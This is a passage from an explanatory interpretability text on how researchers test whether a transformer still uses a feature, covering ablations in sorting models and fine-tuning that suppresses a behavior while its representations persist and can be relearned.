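A model may also use a component's output once and not need it afterward. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports this in two-layer transformers that sort lists of 16 or 32 numbers. Each layer had one attention head, so the two layers together added only four outputs to the embedding.

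Gatmiry and colleagues examined 40 models, 17 of which needed the second attention layer to sort correctly. In these 17, they let the first MLP read the first attention output, then subtracted that output from the residual stream before the second layer. At least 98.5 percent of the predicted numbers stayed the same in each model.

A separate test left the first MLP's output in place for the second layer and subtracted it just before the final readout. In 12 of the 17 models, at least 91 percent of predictions stayed the same. In the other five, only 2 to 47 percent did, so those models' predictions still depended on that output at the final readout.

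Gatmiry and colleagues subtracted the first attention output themselves, though they describe it as "discarded" after the MLP has read it. Their test shows that later layers don't need the output in its original form, but it doesn't show that the model removes it. In GELU-4L, by contrast, six attention heads cancel most of an earlier head's output during a normal run.

Later layers may also use information from the first attention output without reading that output directly. The first MLP computes its output partly from the first attention output, and the second attention layer depends on the result. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave the second attention layer only the first MLP's output, 13 of the 15 models in that test sorted almost exactly as well as before. A researcher who found that later layers no longer need the original attention output would therefore be wrong to conclude that they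 no longer use the information it contained.

They infer that the final readout in the 12 models needs only the embedding and the second layer's outputs, but they describe removing the first layer's two outputs in separate tests. If those two outputs contain the same information, the readout might still work after either one is removed, but not after both are.

### Fine-tuning that suppresses a behavior

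Fine-tuning can stop a model from acting on a feature that it still represents. In an early demonstration, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on correct answers to 21 two-choice tasks, then tried to make it forget each task by fine-tuning it on random answers. The paper measured forgetting as the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared. Since guessing gets 50 percent, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, for example, would be a loss of three quarters of that advantage.

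On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's answers to new questions became close to random, but on commonsense and science questions it often kept answering new questions correctly. Even where the forgetting generalized, linear probes on the model's hidden states could still perform the task reliably, so the random labels had disrupted the link between the representation and the answer without removing the representation.

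In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the process over time, using an artificial grammar whose hidden structure they knew. Each sequence starts from one root symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of lower-level symbols, and further rules expand those in the same way, producing 16 tokens after four levels. Each symbol can be expanded by any of several interchangeable rules. Luo and colleagues pretrained small transformers on all the rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules.

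The deleted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from about 50 percent to nearly zero, but the representations lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify a hidden symbol in sequences that followed the retained rules, then tested it on sequences where a deleted rule had expanded that symbol. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100 percent long after the models had stopped generating such rules.

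The models also still used this information. When a prompt contained deleted rules, they could interpret the prompt and predict a continuation that followed the retained rules, almost as well as an ideal predictor. A test that checked only whether the models generated deleted rules would have missed this.

With much longer fine-tuning, the probe began to fail and the models lost their ability to interpret deleted rules. Luo and colleagues attribute this to random drift in the weights. With the optimizer they used, t steps in a consistent direction move a weight by roughly ηt, where η is the learning rate, while t steps in random directions move it by roughly η√t. A learning rate ten times lower should therefore delay a consistent change tenfold and a random drift a hundredfold. The suppression of generation was delayed as expected for a consistent change, while the loss of the representations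 was delayed as expected for random drift. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented this loss.

Even this late failure isn't evidence of deletion, because the probe never saw deleted rules during training and would also fail if the models began to represent them differently. The injectivity theorem suggests that the vectors still distinguish the prompts, so the information is probably still present, but the models no longer use it to interpret the deleted rules.

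Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a 34-million-parameter model that they pretrained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences changed substantially only after that. They judged the representations by how much shuffling a sentence's words changed its vector, which is a less direct measure than a probe for a known feature.

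### When it is safe to call a feature unused

Whether a feature appears unused depends on which outputs the researchers check. Gatmiry and colleagues compared only the model's top choice, which can stay the same even when the probabilities change a lot. For example, if the top choice in a two-way prediction falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.51, it still ranks first, but the KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one is 0.6 nats.

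The measured effect also depends on the prompts. Bell reports median changes, which would stay small even if an edit ruined the predictions for a third of the prompts. An average is more informative but can still be small when large changes are rare. If an edit changes predictions by 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average change is only 0.005 nats. The feature may be essential for just those prompts, as a feature for French could be in a bilingual model that almost always receives English.

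A feature that doesn't affect the next token can affect a later one. In "the dogs that the man saw bark", the fact that "dogs" is plural matters little for predicting "that", but it determines the form of "bark". Attention can read the vector at "dogs" when the model reaches the verb. To account for this, researchers can add up the Fisher information for every token in the continuation:

F(continuation) = F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + …

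Each term is the average Fisher information for one token, given the tokens before it. No term can be negative in any direction, so counting more tokens never makes a direction look less important. A direction that has little effect on the next-token prediction may therefore have a large effect on the whole continuation.

The claim that a model does not use a feature is easiest to defend near the end of the model, as with phrase boundaries at BERT's final layer, because few remaining components could use it. At a middle layer, a researcher has to consider every later component and every later token that might use the feature.

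The claim that a feature does not affect the output applies only to the current weights, because further training can bring the feature back into use. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports that a suppressed string returned in one small transformer after one to three steps of training on it, depending on which weights the researchers had edited. These counts are too coarse to compare the edits, since even the unedited model took two steps by the same measure. In the bilingual model, Luo and colleagues found that French recovered almost immediately if they reintroduced it before its representations had changed. After 1,000 or more steps of English-only training, the model took almost as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen French took to learn it.

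A successful probe doesn't guarantee quick relearning, though. In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues tested relearning in one model. After the model had lost the behavior but not yet the representations, it relearned the deleted rules at the three higher levels faster than a new model learned them. But relearning slowed as fine-tuning continued, even while the probe's accuracy was close to 100 percent. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned model always took longer than a new one because it first had to undo the suppression.
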